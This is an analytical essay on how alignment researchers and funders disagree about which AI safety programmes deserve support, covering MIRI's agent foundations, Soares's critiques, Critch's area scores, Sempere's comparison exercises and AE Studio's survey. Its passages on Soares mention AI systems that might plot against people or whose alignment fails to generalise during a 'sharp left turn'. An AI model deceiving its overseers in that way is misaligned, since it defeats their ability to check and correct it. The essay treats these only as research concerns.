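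A new result had therefore changed a funding decision but few people's opinions of the programme. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research because of the balance of its advisers' views. It had become more confident only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which is compatible with thinking the work will probably achieve little. A funder who consults enough people will eventually find an enthusiast, although this reviewer's reputation gives the opinion more weight than most. A result that informed everyone should have brought their opinions closer together, but one enthusiast among many sceptics widens the range.

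### Soares on other researchers' plans

In 2022 Soares went through about a dozen approaches to alignment and argued that most of the field was not working on the central problem. He was most worried about a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people invented birth control once they were capable enough.

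One plan Soares criticised was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He objected that nobody knows how to keep a system directed at any chosen goal through a sharp left turn, and that truthfulness is harder to specify than most goals. The plan therefore assumed a solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. One of the researchers behind the proposal replied that they had never meant it to solve the hard part of alignment. They hoped it would leave society better prepared and attract talented people to related questions. The researcher agreed that more people should aim at the central problems, but said the hard part was still too unclear to tackle directly.

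Soares disagreed more deeply with Christiano, whose organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was working on eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI system to report what it knows, including things people can't check. Soares expected the reporting to fail just when people needed it. He thought the system might gain new abilities from something other than its training, much as people gained most of theirs from culture, and its concepts might become too strange to interpret with this method.

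Christiano replied that this was too vague to be useful. His team listed specific ways a system might become more capable, such as learning by trial and error after deployment, and checked whether the team's proposed methods would keep working. He had found real problems but none that looked fatal, and he asked Soares for an example of a fatal one. Christiano had been the adviser most sympathetic to MIRI in 2016, and he added that he probably understood its position better than almost anyone outside the organisation, but he still wasn't persuaded.

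John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Christiano's approach would fail if the hard part was making the problem concrete. Christiano explained that by "concrete" he meant being able to discuss examples of a difficulty, which does not require a formal definition. Wentworth largely accepted this. The exchange narrowed their disagreement about how to do research, but Soares and Christiano were no closer on whether a sharp left turn was likely.

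Soares also criticised the approach of training systems carefully, watching for known problems and hoping for the best, which he attributed, with some caricature, to Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Ngo replied that he gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and objected mainly to Soares's confidence. Shah agreed that the plans he favoured mostly did not address a sharp left turn, but he thought such a turn unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the situations he did expect. He had also found it hard to understand why Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought it so likely.

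Soares was kinder to two other programmes. He praised Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, because success would solve a large part of the problem. He also supported interpretability, but he thought it could solve the central problem only if researchers came to understand an advanced AI system well enough to redirect its goals, and he doubted they would.

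Soares was not confident in agent foundations either. He had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed. He expected that, at the pace of the previous decade, research like MIRI's would take about a century to understand minds well enough to align them, though early breakthroughs or many more researchers might shorten this. He acknowledged that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost everyone doing original work that he thought would help with the central problem if it succeeded. It was therefore no coincidence that he thought well of the researchers MIRI supported.

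He claimed that most other programmes would leave the central problem unsolved even if they achieved all their goals. Someone could accept this and still prefer one of those programmes because it had a much better chance of achieving something useful.

### Value that depends on how hard alignment is

Many of these disagreements stem from different views about how hard alignment is. Suppose an extra researcher in programme A, perhaps agent foundations, adds 100 units of value if alignment is hard and 1 if it is easy. For programme B, perhaps work on improving current training methods, these values are reversed. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is hard values an extra researcher at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1 units in A and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 units in B.

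| Chance that alignment is hard | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.1 | 10.9 | A is about 8 times as valuable |
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.5 | Equal |
| 20% | 20.8 | 80.2 | B is about 4 times as valuable |
| 10% | 10.9 | 90.1 | B is about 8 times as valuable |

In every row, one programme will turn out to be worth 100 times as much as the other, but none of the four people thinks that either is ten times as valuable in expectation. To think so, a person would have to be about 92% confident either that alignment is hard or that it is easy.

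If the person at 90% and the person at 10% average their estimates, the two programmes come out equal, but only because of uncertainty about how hard alignment is. A funder who learned the answer before choosing would get 100 units from the next researcher, instead of an expected 50.5. Research that showed how hard alignment is could therefore be worth nearly as much as either programme. If nobody can find out in time and each programme has diminishing returns, it makes sense to fund some of both.

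The example favours A, however. If even the right kind of research would take a century, an extra researcher on A might be worth only 5 units when alignment is hard. Someone 90% sure that it is hard would then value A at 4.6 and B at 10.9, and would prefer A only if they were more than 96% sure. A programme that addresses the hard case is therefore the better choice only if that case is likely enough and the programme would make enough progress in it.

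Someone who favours A can reply that B is probably worth much less than 100 when alignment is easy, because AI companies would then solve it without much extra help. If B is worth only 5 in that case, A is better for anyone who thinks alignment is more likely to be hard than easy. Soares argued instead that one of 100 researchers working directly on the hard problem was much more likely to succeed than the problem was to turn out not to exist. But only a handful of people were doing this research at the time, far fewer than the 100 in his comparison.

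### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2017 MIRI started a separate set of research projects, most of which it kept private, while continuing its work on agent foundations. In December 2020 it reported that the newer projects had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. Because that limited progress was in the newer projects, it doesn't directly confirm Open Philanthropy's criticisms of agent foundations.

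MIRI announced a larger change in January 2024, when it put policy first, public communication second and research third. It mainly sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become more doubtful that technical alignment research would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. Its agent foundations team left later that year. Other researchers continued to work in the area, and the 2025 expert survey included embedded agency and decision theory.

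These events support only some of the critics' claims. Open Philanthropy had judged that progress was slow, and Soares largely conceded this with his estimate of a century. Open Philanthropy had also judged that agent foundations was less relevant than other research, but MIRI did not concede that. Dewey had been fairly optimistic about the alternatives, while MIRI came to believe that the whole field, including those alternatives, would probably be too slow.

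The 2016 advisers thought agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Developers have since built the leading AI systems with deep learning, which makes that scenario more plausible. Dewey's critics and supporters could therefore now agree that an extra researcher in agent foundations is less valuable than in 2016, even if they still disagree about how hard alignment is or whether anything else will work.

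### What unequal information can still explain

By 2022 the two sides had been talking for many years. Dewey had based his opinion of MIRI's staff on five years of conversations and a great deal of their writing. He and others at Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed arguments for agent foundations, but they never found a version that both captured MIRI's views well and persuaded them. If the disagreement had come mainly from facts that people could tell each other, this much discussion should have removed most of it.

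Soares had shown only a few of his imagined dialogues to the people in them, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. Wentworth and several others said that he had described their work inaccurately. Their corrections matter for his verdicts on particular plans. But Shah accepted that his own preferred plans did not address a sharp left turn, and he and Soares still disagreed about whether they needed to.

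In years of work on the problem, MIRI's researchers may also have learned things they could not easily explain. Dewey gave this possibility some weight, and said the optimism of MIRI's staff considerably raised the lowest probability he was willing to give agent foundations. Christiano, however, thought Soares's intuitions had not yet had much chance to be tested against reality or formal reasoning, and were probably too imprecise to guide research priorities.

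If MIRI knew something its critics did not, people who spent longer with its ideas should have moved towards its view. Christiano's relative optimism in 2016 fits this prediction, but his position in 2022 does not. The optimism of MIRI's own staff is weaker evidence because people who were already optimistic were more likely to work there. With so few people to compare, this is only modest evidence that MIRI had no such knowledge.

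Different assumptions about the world explain more of the disagreement. Soares expected a sharp left turn, Shah thought one unlikely, and Ngo was uncertain. Their views depended on their answers to many other questions, such as where an AI system's abilities come from and whether problems in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that when a dispute, like this one, covers many linked questions, each side may have no neutral way to judge whether the other is equally reliable.

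New results could settle some of these questions, but the two sides also disagreed about how much evidence to expect. Dewey thought that if a lack of basic theory did make AI dangerous, some informative failures would probably appear in earlier, less powerful systems. On his view, a long run of increasingly capable systems without such failures would be evidence that the missing theory mattered less than MIRI believed. Soares expected little more advance evidence than researchers already had. He thought AI systems could go on behaving well until shortly before a sharp left turn, so their good behaviour would give him little reason to change his mind.

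## Researchers who put numbers on the comparison, 2020 to 2022

Most people who argued about agent foundations never said how much more valuable they thought its rivals were. Between 2020 and 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, each published explicit ratings of many research areas or projects. Critch published his own ratings, while Sempere collected other people's. Sempere also asked for some judgements in more than one way, so his results show how consistent each person's ratings were.

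### Critch's scores for ten areas

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas out of ten on three scales: helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much new contributions to the area would reduce existential risk, whoever ends up using them, so an area loses marks if companies would mainly use its results to release products sooner. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would learn from working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed, however fashionable the topic is. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

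| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making a model's reasoning legible to people | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
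| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stopping systems from doing incidental damage | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | What agents and decisions are | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
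| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability in conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Critch thought technical research mainly helps by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure on AI developers to meet a standard. A company cannot easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if researchers have already published a way to comply with it. He rated interpretability highly partly for this reason, and partly because companies and countries that can inspect each other's systems may find it easier to cooperate. He gave preference learning a low rating because advertisers and product teams already pay for it. He expected progress there to bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties. He took the same view of most alignment research, which he defined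 narrowly as getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants.

Agent foundations came near the bottom for helpfulness but top for educational value and neglect. Critch explained its educational value with a calculation. Suppose AI systems carry out a million operations, such as taking over a task from a person or upgrading another system, and any one could end in catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that all are safe, someone would have to be about 99.99994% sure of each. He thought people need to understand agents and their decisions very well to be that sure. The low mark for helpfulness is an average of good and bad effects, since the same understanding might help a company manipulate public opinion. One reader pointed out that the table doesn't distinguish areas that do very little from areas that do a lot of both good and harm.

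Critch had worked on agent foundations himself and co-invented logical induction, the result that later impressed Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer. Loyalty to his own programme therefore can't easily explain why he gave interpretability 8 and agent foundations 3. But he had also spent two years writing about risks that arise when many people and many AI systems interact, and he gave most of his highest marks to areas concerned with groups and institutions, so his loyalty may have shifted to that work.

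The scores have no stated unit. If they are plain quantities, the largest ratio in the helpfulness column is 8 to 1, so no area is vastly better than another. The value of one more researcher also depends on neglect. Critch did not combine his scales, but multiplying helpfulness by neglect for 2020 gives 56 for accountability, 48 for interpretability, 24 for agent foundations and 1 for preference learning. By that measure, several areas are vastly better than preference learning, while interpretability is only twice as good as agent foundations. Either calculation is defensible, and whether any area passes the tenfold threshold depends on which one is used.

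Critch wrote his assessments with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers and warned that this would make them more variable. His independence is an advantage for anyone pooling opinions. A rater who ignores colleagues may make larger errors but shares fewer of theirs, and averaging does not remove shared errors.

### Objections to the scores

Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, wrote that most of the unusual views in Critch's post seemed to come from unusual estimates of the size of various risks, and that an argument about their relative size was the main thing that would change his own mind.

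One of their disagreements was about how companies decide when to release an AI system. Critch assumed that they release it once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so robustness research brings the release forward without making the released system safer. Christiano suggested that companies want a good enough total across several qualities, such as reliability and speed. If reliability became easier to achieve, they would release systems that were more reliable and somewhat slower, which would be a gain for safety. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Whether robustness research deserves 1 out of 10 or a much higher mark depends a good deal on how companies make this decision, and neither man offered data on it.

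Christiano and Critch also disagreed about what happens if researchers learn to align one AI system with one user. Christiano expected firms and governments to use aligned systems much as they use staff, so existing institutions would keep coordinating people's interests. He was surprised by how much higher Critch rated computational social choice than other areas, and said he would have ranked them differently. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not make society healthier and might speed up its destruction. He attributed the largest share of existential risk to problems other than individual systems failing to do what their users or creators wanted.

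Rohin Shah objected to Critch's ranking while accepting most of his premises. Governance demands will usually be of the form "make your AI system satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase such as "fair". To comply, a developer must work out which behaviour counts as P, find a training signal that rewards it, and check that the system still behaves that way in new situations. Much of preference learning is about finding that signal, and robustness research is about behaviour in new situations. On Shah's argument, these two areas, which are at the bottom of Critch's table, are among the best ways to do what Critch most wanted done. Critch did not reply to this comment. If Shah is right, Critch gave the areas low marks because he reasoned wrongly from his own assumptions, and researchers ought to be able to correct that mistake through discussion.

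Koen Holtman started from the same principle as Critch but reached a different ranking. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, where regulators require extensive records, audit them and can keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without new technology, so he thought a lack of research on interpretability, fairness or accountability was not holding oversight back, and he marked all three down. He also wanted more work on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction), which Critch had not scored. Holtman's experience is a fair example of unequal information, because he knew from practice how another industry handles oversight, but it doesn't show how useful interpretability is for other purposes.

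Vanessa Kosoy distinguished aligning one AI system with one user from aligning all AI systems with society. She said that which deserves more effort depends on how fast each would advance anyway, how hard each is, whether one has to come first, and how bad it would be if AI served only a small part of the population. She was not convinced that Critch had the balance right, and asked for more detailed arguments about these factors. He responded with a second essay describing how society might fail even if individual systems did what their users wanted.

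The two sides reached agreement in one exchange. Daniel Filan complained that Critch wrote as if public demands for accountability were reliably good, when in Filan's view regulation often protects established companies or reflects ignorance. Critch disputed the analysis but accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. He still defended his scores throughout. Most of the disagreement concerned how companies and governments will behave once AI is very capable, and in 2020 nobody had the information to settle it. Shah suspected that he and Critch might agree about how strongly companies are motivated to align their own systems. If so, they differed mainly because Shah was much more optimistic about ordinary governance.

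### Fifteen documents, compared in pairs

Critch scored each area directly. The other common way to measure opinion is to ask people to compare items two at a time. Perez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, say this method is becoming more popular because it is simple, though turning the answers into a scale takes more analysis. If each answer is a ratio, such as "A is worth ten times as much as B", the method also avoids the doubt about what units Critch's scores are in.

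In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (March 2022), Sempere asked six people he respected to compare the value of 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. All six were involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Each spent one to two hours on the task.

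Users of an app compared two documents at a time and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, which puts small groups in order and then merges them. Sorting 15 items this way takes at most 45 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 105. Merge sort also prevents anyone from ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A, but the sizes of their ratios can still be inconsistent with one another.

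To turn the answers into a scale, Sempere assigned a value of 1 to a reference document, a paper on how targets go wrong when people optimise for them. He then looked for every chain of comparisons from another document to the reference that went either always up or always down in value. In his example, one chain leads from document B to the reference through two other documents, with ratios of 3, 2 and 10, which gives B a value of 3 × 2 × 10 = 60. Another chain gives 5 × 4 = 20, and a direct comparison gives 25. B's final value is the geometric mean of these, the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. Taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging logarithms, so the result doesn't depend on which document is the unit.

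If people's answers are consistent, a few comparisons determine the rest. *Relative value functions*, an essay on the same approach, gives the example of valuing two conferences and two forum posts. A person compares the conferences with each other, the posts with each other, and one conference with one post, and the other three ratios follow. But all four ratios between a conference and a post depend on the last comparison, which is the hard one. If it is wrong by a factor of ten, so are all four. The same problem arises in comparing research programmes, because a specialist can often rank projects within a programme quite well but has to guess how that programme compares with another.

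### Agreement on order, disagreement on size

Sempere found the six orderings "pretty consistent", with some exceptions. Linch Zhang ranked one of his own posts much higher than the others did, and another lower than most did. Fin Moorhouse ranked a database of organisations that work on long-term risks unusually high. The group also disagreed about a collection of psychology findings that had failed to hold up.

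They agreed much less about how large the differences were. Moorhouse judged the most valuable document to be worth about 126,000 times as much as the least valuable, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Gavin Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude. Everyone in the group therefore believed that research varies enormously in value, but a funder who asked them how much more to pay for one piece than for another would have received very different answers.

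This is weak evidence about alignment programmes. Any list that includes both a forum comment and Shannon's paper will show a huge range, whereas at least some competent people have chosen to spend years on the programmes that compete for alignment funding. Hauke Hillebrandt, a commenter, cited an essay arguing that charities mostly differ in expected cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than 5 within a field. Leech defended his figure by comparing a short wiki entry with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI. He estimated that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue over 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplied together, these factors come to 11 orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a wiki entry and a famous book, but the range Hillebrandt cited is probably a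 better starting point for comparing two programmes in one field.

The different ranges also make the ratings hard to average. If Leech's ratings were simply Moorhouse's stretched over a wider range, a gap that Moorhouse rated as a hundredfold would be about 87,000-fold for Leech, and Leech would dominate the average even on a logarithmic scale. Another commenter proposed rescaling everyone's ratings to the same spread, and Sempere said his next version would express each item as a share of the total value that a person saw. Either change would give the raters more equal influence. But rescaling to a common spread assumes that nobody knows better than anyone else how unequal research is in value, and this is part of what the general claim is about.

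### Raters who contradict themselves

Some of the largest discrepancies were within one person's answers. Misha Yagudin rated one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Those ratings make the first 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly in the app, he answered 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent and generally succeeded, but Sempere reported that one of Leech's ratios was 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

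Yagudin's two answers differ by a factor of 12, which is larger than the threshold for "vastly better". The discrepancy comes from four judgements, three in the chain and one direct. If each had an independent error of the same typical size on a log scale, the discrepancy would typically be twice the error in one judgement on that scale, so a factor of 12 would correspond to an error of a factor of about 3.5 in each judgement. The same calculation for Leech's worst case gives a factor of about 70. Sempere picked these examples because they were striking, so they overstate the usual error. He suggested measuring each person's inconsistency systematically but did not do so in this exercise.

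Yagudin knew the same things each time he answered, so unequal information can't explain these contradictions. Some of the disagreement between people must therefore be the same kind of noise, and averaging over more comparisons should reduce it. The errors are also probably too large to ignore in a dispute about factors of ten. Someone who says one programme is worth thirty times another might have said three times, or three hundred, if they had reached the figure through different comparisons.

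Part of the trouble was that participants weren't sure what they were estimating. Some asked whether "value" meant everything that followed from a piece of research, or only what would not have happened without it. Zhang said he had little intuition about the second quantity unless he had thought about a case at length. It might depend, for example, on whether a particular funder had made a better or worse decision after reading a report. Sempere had hoped to treat the group's average as close to the truth and build forecasts on it, but after seeing the results he preferred to improve the method first.

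Leech proposed that the group discuss the items on which they differed most and then rate everything again, and he expected more agreement the second time. This remedy assumes that they disagreed mainly because some knew things that others didn't. He argued that it is hard for one person to think of all the relevant facts, and that a large difference probably means someone knows something important, such as how few buyers of a famous book read it. He added that the exercise would fail to the extent that some members were more persuasive, more pliable or of higher status than others.

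### Nine AI safety grants

That September, Sempere (2022) followed much the same plan in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. The participants were Leech, Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Filan and one anonymous person. The first four had also taken part in March. They rated nine grants, including support for research on AI governance at Oxford, a scholarship for two researchers, a MIRI programme to retrain engineers, fellowships for doctoral students, and a series of policy seminars. Several of these grants pay for people or policy work, so the experiment only partly compares research programmes.

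The question was clearer this time. Participants estimated how much good each grant had done compared with what would have happened without it, which is realised rather than expected value. They estimated this for whole grants, which ranged from about $100,000 to $1.1 million, rather than per dollar. A $100,000 grant that did a tenth as much good as the largest one would have done slightly more good per dollar.

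Participants first made two sets of estimates, as ranges instead of single numbers. One set came from the pairwise app. For the other, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each with a reference grant in its category, and then compared the reference grants with something larger, a year of Christiano's work. One participant estimated that such a year would reduce existential risk by 0.03%. Each person then saw both sets of results and gave a best guess. About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and everyone made new estimates.

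The same person often gave incompatible answers under the two methods. Five people and nine grants produced 45 pairs of 90% intervals, and in 19 of them the intervals did not overlap. One participant had a single mismatch and another had six.

This shows that the intervals were too narrow, even though nobody knows the true values. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the true value, both intervals would contain it in at least 80% of pairs, and would therefore overlap, but only 58% of pairs overlapped. The cases are not independent, since a shift in one person's scale could cause several mismatches at once. Sempere's processing may also have caused a few, because he used geometric means, which don't work when some estimates are negative. But these people had some expertise in AI safety and knew the grants, and their answers still changed a good deal with the method, even though,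 as in March, they had the same information both times.

Participants assigned most of the value to very few grants. One gave the Oxford grant 71 out of 100 units, the scholarship 21.2, and the other seven grants 7.8 in total. This person therefore thought the Oxford grant had done about 64 times as much good as the average grant among those seven. Many other participants also gave most of the total to one grant, and the group widely regarded several grants as close to worthless. Sempere compared the pattern to a power law, though a little flatter.

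This is some support for the general claim, from people looking at projects that one funder had already selected. The ratios are large mainly because the weakest grants achieved so little. In this person's ratings, the best grant was only 3.3 times as valuable as the second best, so a funder choosing between two strong candidates would not have found anything close to a tenfold difference.

### How much the discussion achieved

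After the discussion, Sempere judged the estimates "fairly concordant" because people's intervals overlapped. On a scale where all nine grants add up to about 100, the six participants' intervals for the Oxford grant were 0.1 to 1,000, −16 to 54, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90.

Overlap is a weak standard here. An interval from 0.1 to 1,000 covers four orders of magnitude and would overlap with almost any answer, including both 0.1 to 0.2 and 800 to 900, which differ by a factor of about 6,000. The person who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, and so disagreed seriously with someone whose lowest figure was 48. Their answers still count as concordant because the intervals overlap between 48 and 54.

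The midpoints are better evidence of agreement. On a log scale, four of the six intervals have midpoints between 60 and 73, so four people had roughly the same central estimate for the most important grant. The other two midpoints were well below that range. This closeness is partly due to the scale, because two people who each give a grant more than half of 100 units can't differ about it by more than a factor of two. They might still disagree a hundredfold about a minor grant, if one gives it 1 unit and the other 0.01, but that gap is less than one unit and easy to miss.

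It is also hard to say how much closer the estimates became. Sempere tested whether one person's two intervals overlapped before the discussion, but whether different people's intervals overlapped after it. He accidentally collected means the first time and medians the second, which can differ greatly for wide ranges. Participants had also switched from comparing pairs to dividing up 100 units, which some found easier. With a month and another attempt as well, their estimates might have become steadier without any discussion. Nobody repeated the estimates without discussing them, so these effects can't be separated.

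One of the six didn't attend the discussion and only read the notes, which pass on facts and arguments with less pressure to conform. If people who read notes changed their estimates as much as people who talked, information would explain the changes better than pressure to conform would, but one reader is too few to show this.

Sempere recognised that participants might have agreed because they had learned the same facts or because of social pressure. He added that deference can improve the estimates if the group correctly identifies who knows most about each grant. He regarded the convergence as a weak positive sign of accuracy, and suggested asking a separate group to rate the grants independently. One participant later put the agreement down to common sense, saying that people had mostly moved points from one grant to another. A commenter on the March exercise, citing research on evaluators,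 had suggested that a group may converge on too low a figure for an unusual project, because people who tell each other their views sometimes give more weight to each other's criticisms than to each other's praise.

Before the participants talked to each other, Sempere had also given them all a briefing on the grants that included some of his own opinions, which some found useful and others said they mostly ignored. The briefing can't explain why their estimates later moved closer together, since everyone had it from the start. But it may have led them to make the same errors, which is a reason to trust their final agreement less.

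If people's estimates differed because they had different information, discussion should bring the estimates closer together, and they probably did come somewhat closer. The exercise therefore mildly supports that explanation. Sempere did not report who changed their mind about which grant, or what fact persuaded them, which would have been stronger evidence. His evidence of inconsistency is firmer because it requires no assumption about why people changed their estimates.

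For important decisions, Sempere recommended writing out how a project is supposed to work and estimating each step. His quick example was the Oxford governance group. He assumed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then come from Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the company to build it. In that case, he guessed, the group's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He calculated that the group reduced existential risk by about 0.081 percentage points. His numbers actually multiply to about 0.16 percentage points, twice as much. Readers can find this mistake because he wrote out the steps, whereas they could not check a bare rating of 71 units out of 100. The estimate is still very uncertain. Sempere said that a better figure for the last step might be anywhere from under 0.5% to over 5%, so that step alone could change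 the result by a factor of ten.

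## Two open surveys of the alignment community

Sempere's exercises each had six participants, too few to show whether experienced people agree with each other more than newcomers do. Two larger surveys in 2024 were open to volunteers from the wider community. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, received responses from about 125 alignment researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander used answers from 50 people with experience in alignment, especially in alignment grantmaking.

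### AE Studio's ranking of research directions

AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. It offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each respondent with a current grant for alignment research. It surveyed effective altruists at the same time and published both sets of results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The alignment researchers filled in questionnaires about their personality and moral values, then rated several research directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They also predicted how the community as a whole would answer.

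The research directions in the survey came from an earlier edition of Arb Research's review, which sorted the field into four broad categories. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. Other work on present-day models, such as preventing deception and making a model's goals robust, came next. Respondents were less enthusiastic about having AI systems solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory, which includes provably safe designs and corrigibility. Critch had also scored interpretability well above agent foundations for helpfulness.

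The categories are broad, so the ranking doesn't show whether respondents preferred interpretability or evaluations. A later survey of specialists asked about much narrower areas.

AE Studio converted the answers into points, from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising". Like Critch's scores, these points have no stated unit, so they can't show that any direction is vastly better than another.

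Even the order depends on what respondents meant by "promising". In the EA Forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher from Rethink Priorities, which also surveys effective altruists, pointed out that people could rate everything as promising. They might also call something promising because it is new and undeveloped, but still want most of the money to go to something established. AE Studio agreed that the Rethink Priorities question, which asked how much priority each cause should have, was a better guide to specific action. The exchange was about charitable causes, but the same ambiguity affects ratings of research directions.

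### What accurate predictions are evidence of

Respondents accurately predicted the community's order of preference. This is evidence that they knew what their colleagues thought, but not that their colleagues were right. A researcher can learn which programmes are popular from job adverts, grants and conversations without learning whether any of them will reduce the risk from AI. If respondents also based their own ratings partly on what they believed others thought, their predictions would be accurate and they would share each other's mistakes.

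In their written comments, some respondents worried that the field is small and insular, that a few thought leaders influence it too much, and that it has no objective measure of whether research is working. AE Studio had strong views of its own on the questions, and partly for that reason it used a language model to summarise the comments, so it is hard to tell how common these worries were.

The average prediction can be accurate even if people don't know their colleagues' opinions. If everyone assumed that the community agreed with them, the average prediction would equal the average opinion, however much individuals disagreed. Respondents evidently did not assume this about everything. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected the community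 to see alignment research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible. They may have predicted their colleagues' views on research directions more accurately because hiring and funding make those preferences more visible.

Alignment researchers do not always seem to know where the field stands. CaML, which was using polls to guide its own research, reports in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* that people it had talked to had "very different intuitions" about the community's views on the issues it polled.

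Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. But they generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem by then, or that existing programmes covered the plausible approaches well. A favourable rating for evaluations may therefore mean only that a respondent prefers them to the other options.

AE Studio concluded that researchers should pursue more neglected approaches. It declared an interest in such approaches, and expected that most would count as theory, the least popular category. It suspected that researchers favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. It also suspected that these directions were a "local optimum", better than similar alternatives but not the best strategy overall. This could be true, but good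 work would also tend to be popular and make measurable progress. Respondents' doubts about the field's coverage are a reason to explore further, but someone can believe that the field is missing something important without knowing what it is.

### How a clear order can hide disagreement

AE Studio's report concentrates on the average ratings. AE Studio also released the anonymised answers and the code for analysing them through its *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can calculate how much individual ratings of each direction vary. The invented figures below show how much respondents can disagree even when the average ratings give a clear order.

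| Rating | Points | Evaluations | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very promising | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Somewhat promising | 1 | 28% | 24% |
| Neutral | 0 | 12% | 20% |
| Somewhat unpromising | −1 | 12% | 20% |
| Very unpromising | −2 | 8% | 16% |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.12 |

If 125 people gave these answers, and each person's opinion of evaluations were unrelated to their opinion of theory, the gap between the averages would be about four times its standard error. Another 125 people from the same community would almost certainly put the averages in the same order. Even so, under these assumptions about a quarter of respondents would rate theory above evaluations, and another fifth would rate them equally.

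Different groups can produce the same average. Theory would still score 0.12 if 88% of respondents were neutral and 12% thought it somewhat promising, but then no one would have a strong opinion. In the table, a fifth of respondents think theory very promising. They might know something that the others don't, or they might just enjoy mathematics. We can't tell which from the average, though it would help to know whether these respondents had more experience or came from other programmes.

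AE Studio and the Rethink Priorities researcher had a similar disagreement about effective altruists' views on longtermism, the idea that improving the long-term future should be a priority. AE Studio described its respondents as lukewarm, while the researcher thought the community was divided. The average could not settle the question, so both looked at how answers varied. The researcher cited Rethink Priorities' larger surveys, in which more involved people gave higher priority to AI risks and less involved people to global poverty. AE Studio replied that its own respondents' answers did not form two separate peaks.

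### Whether the respondents were typical

One commenter on the alignment survey gave up partway through because it was long and asked about things that did not interest them. They expected most respondents to be junior, less involved in the field and less protective of their time. They also thought many established researchers would not answer questions from a largely unknown for-profit company. The commenter admitted this was speculation.

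AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. AE Studio added that the survey took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation worked out to $160 an hour.

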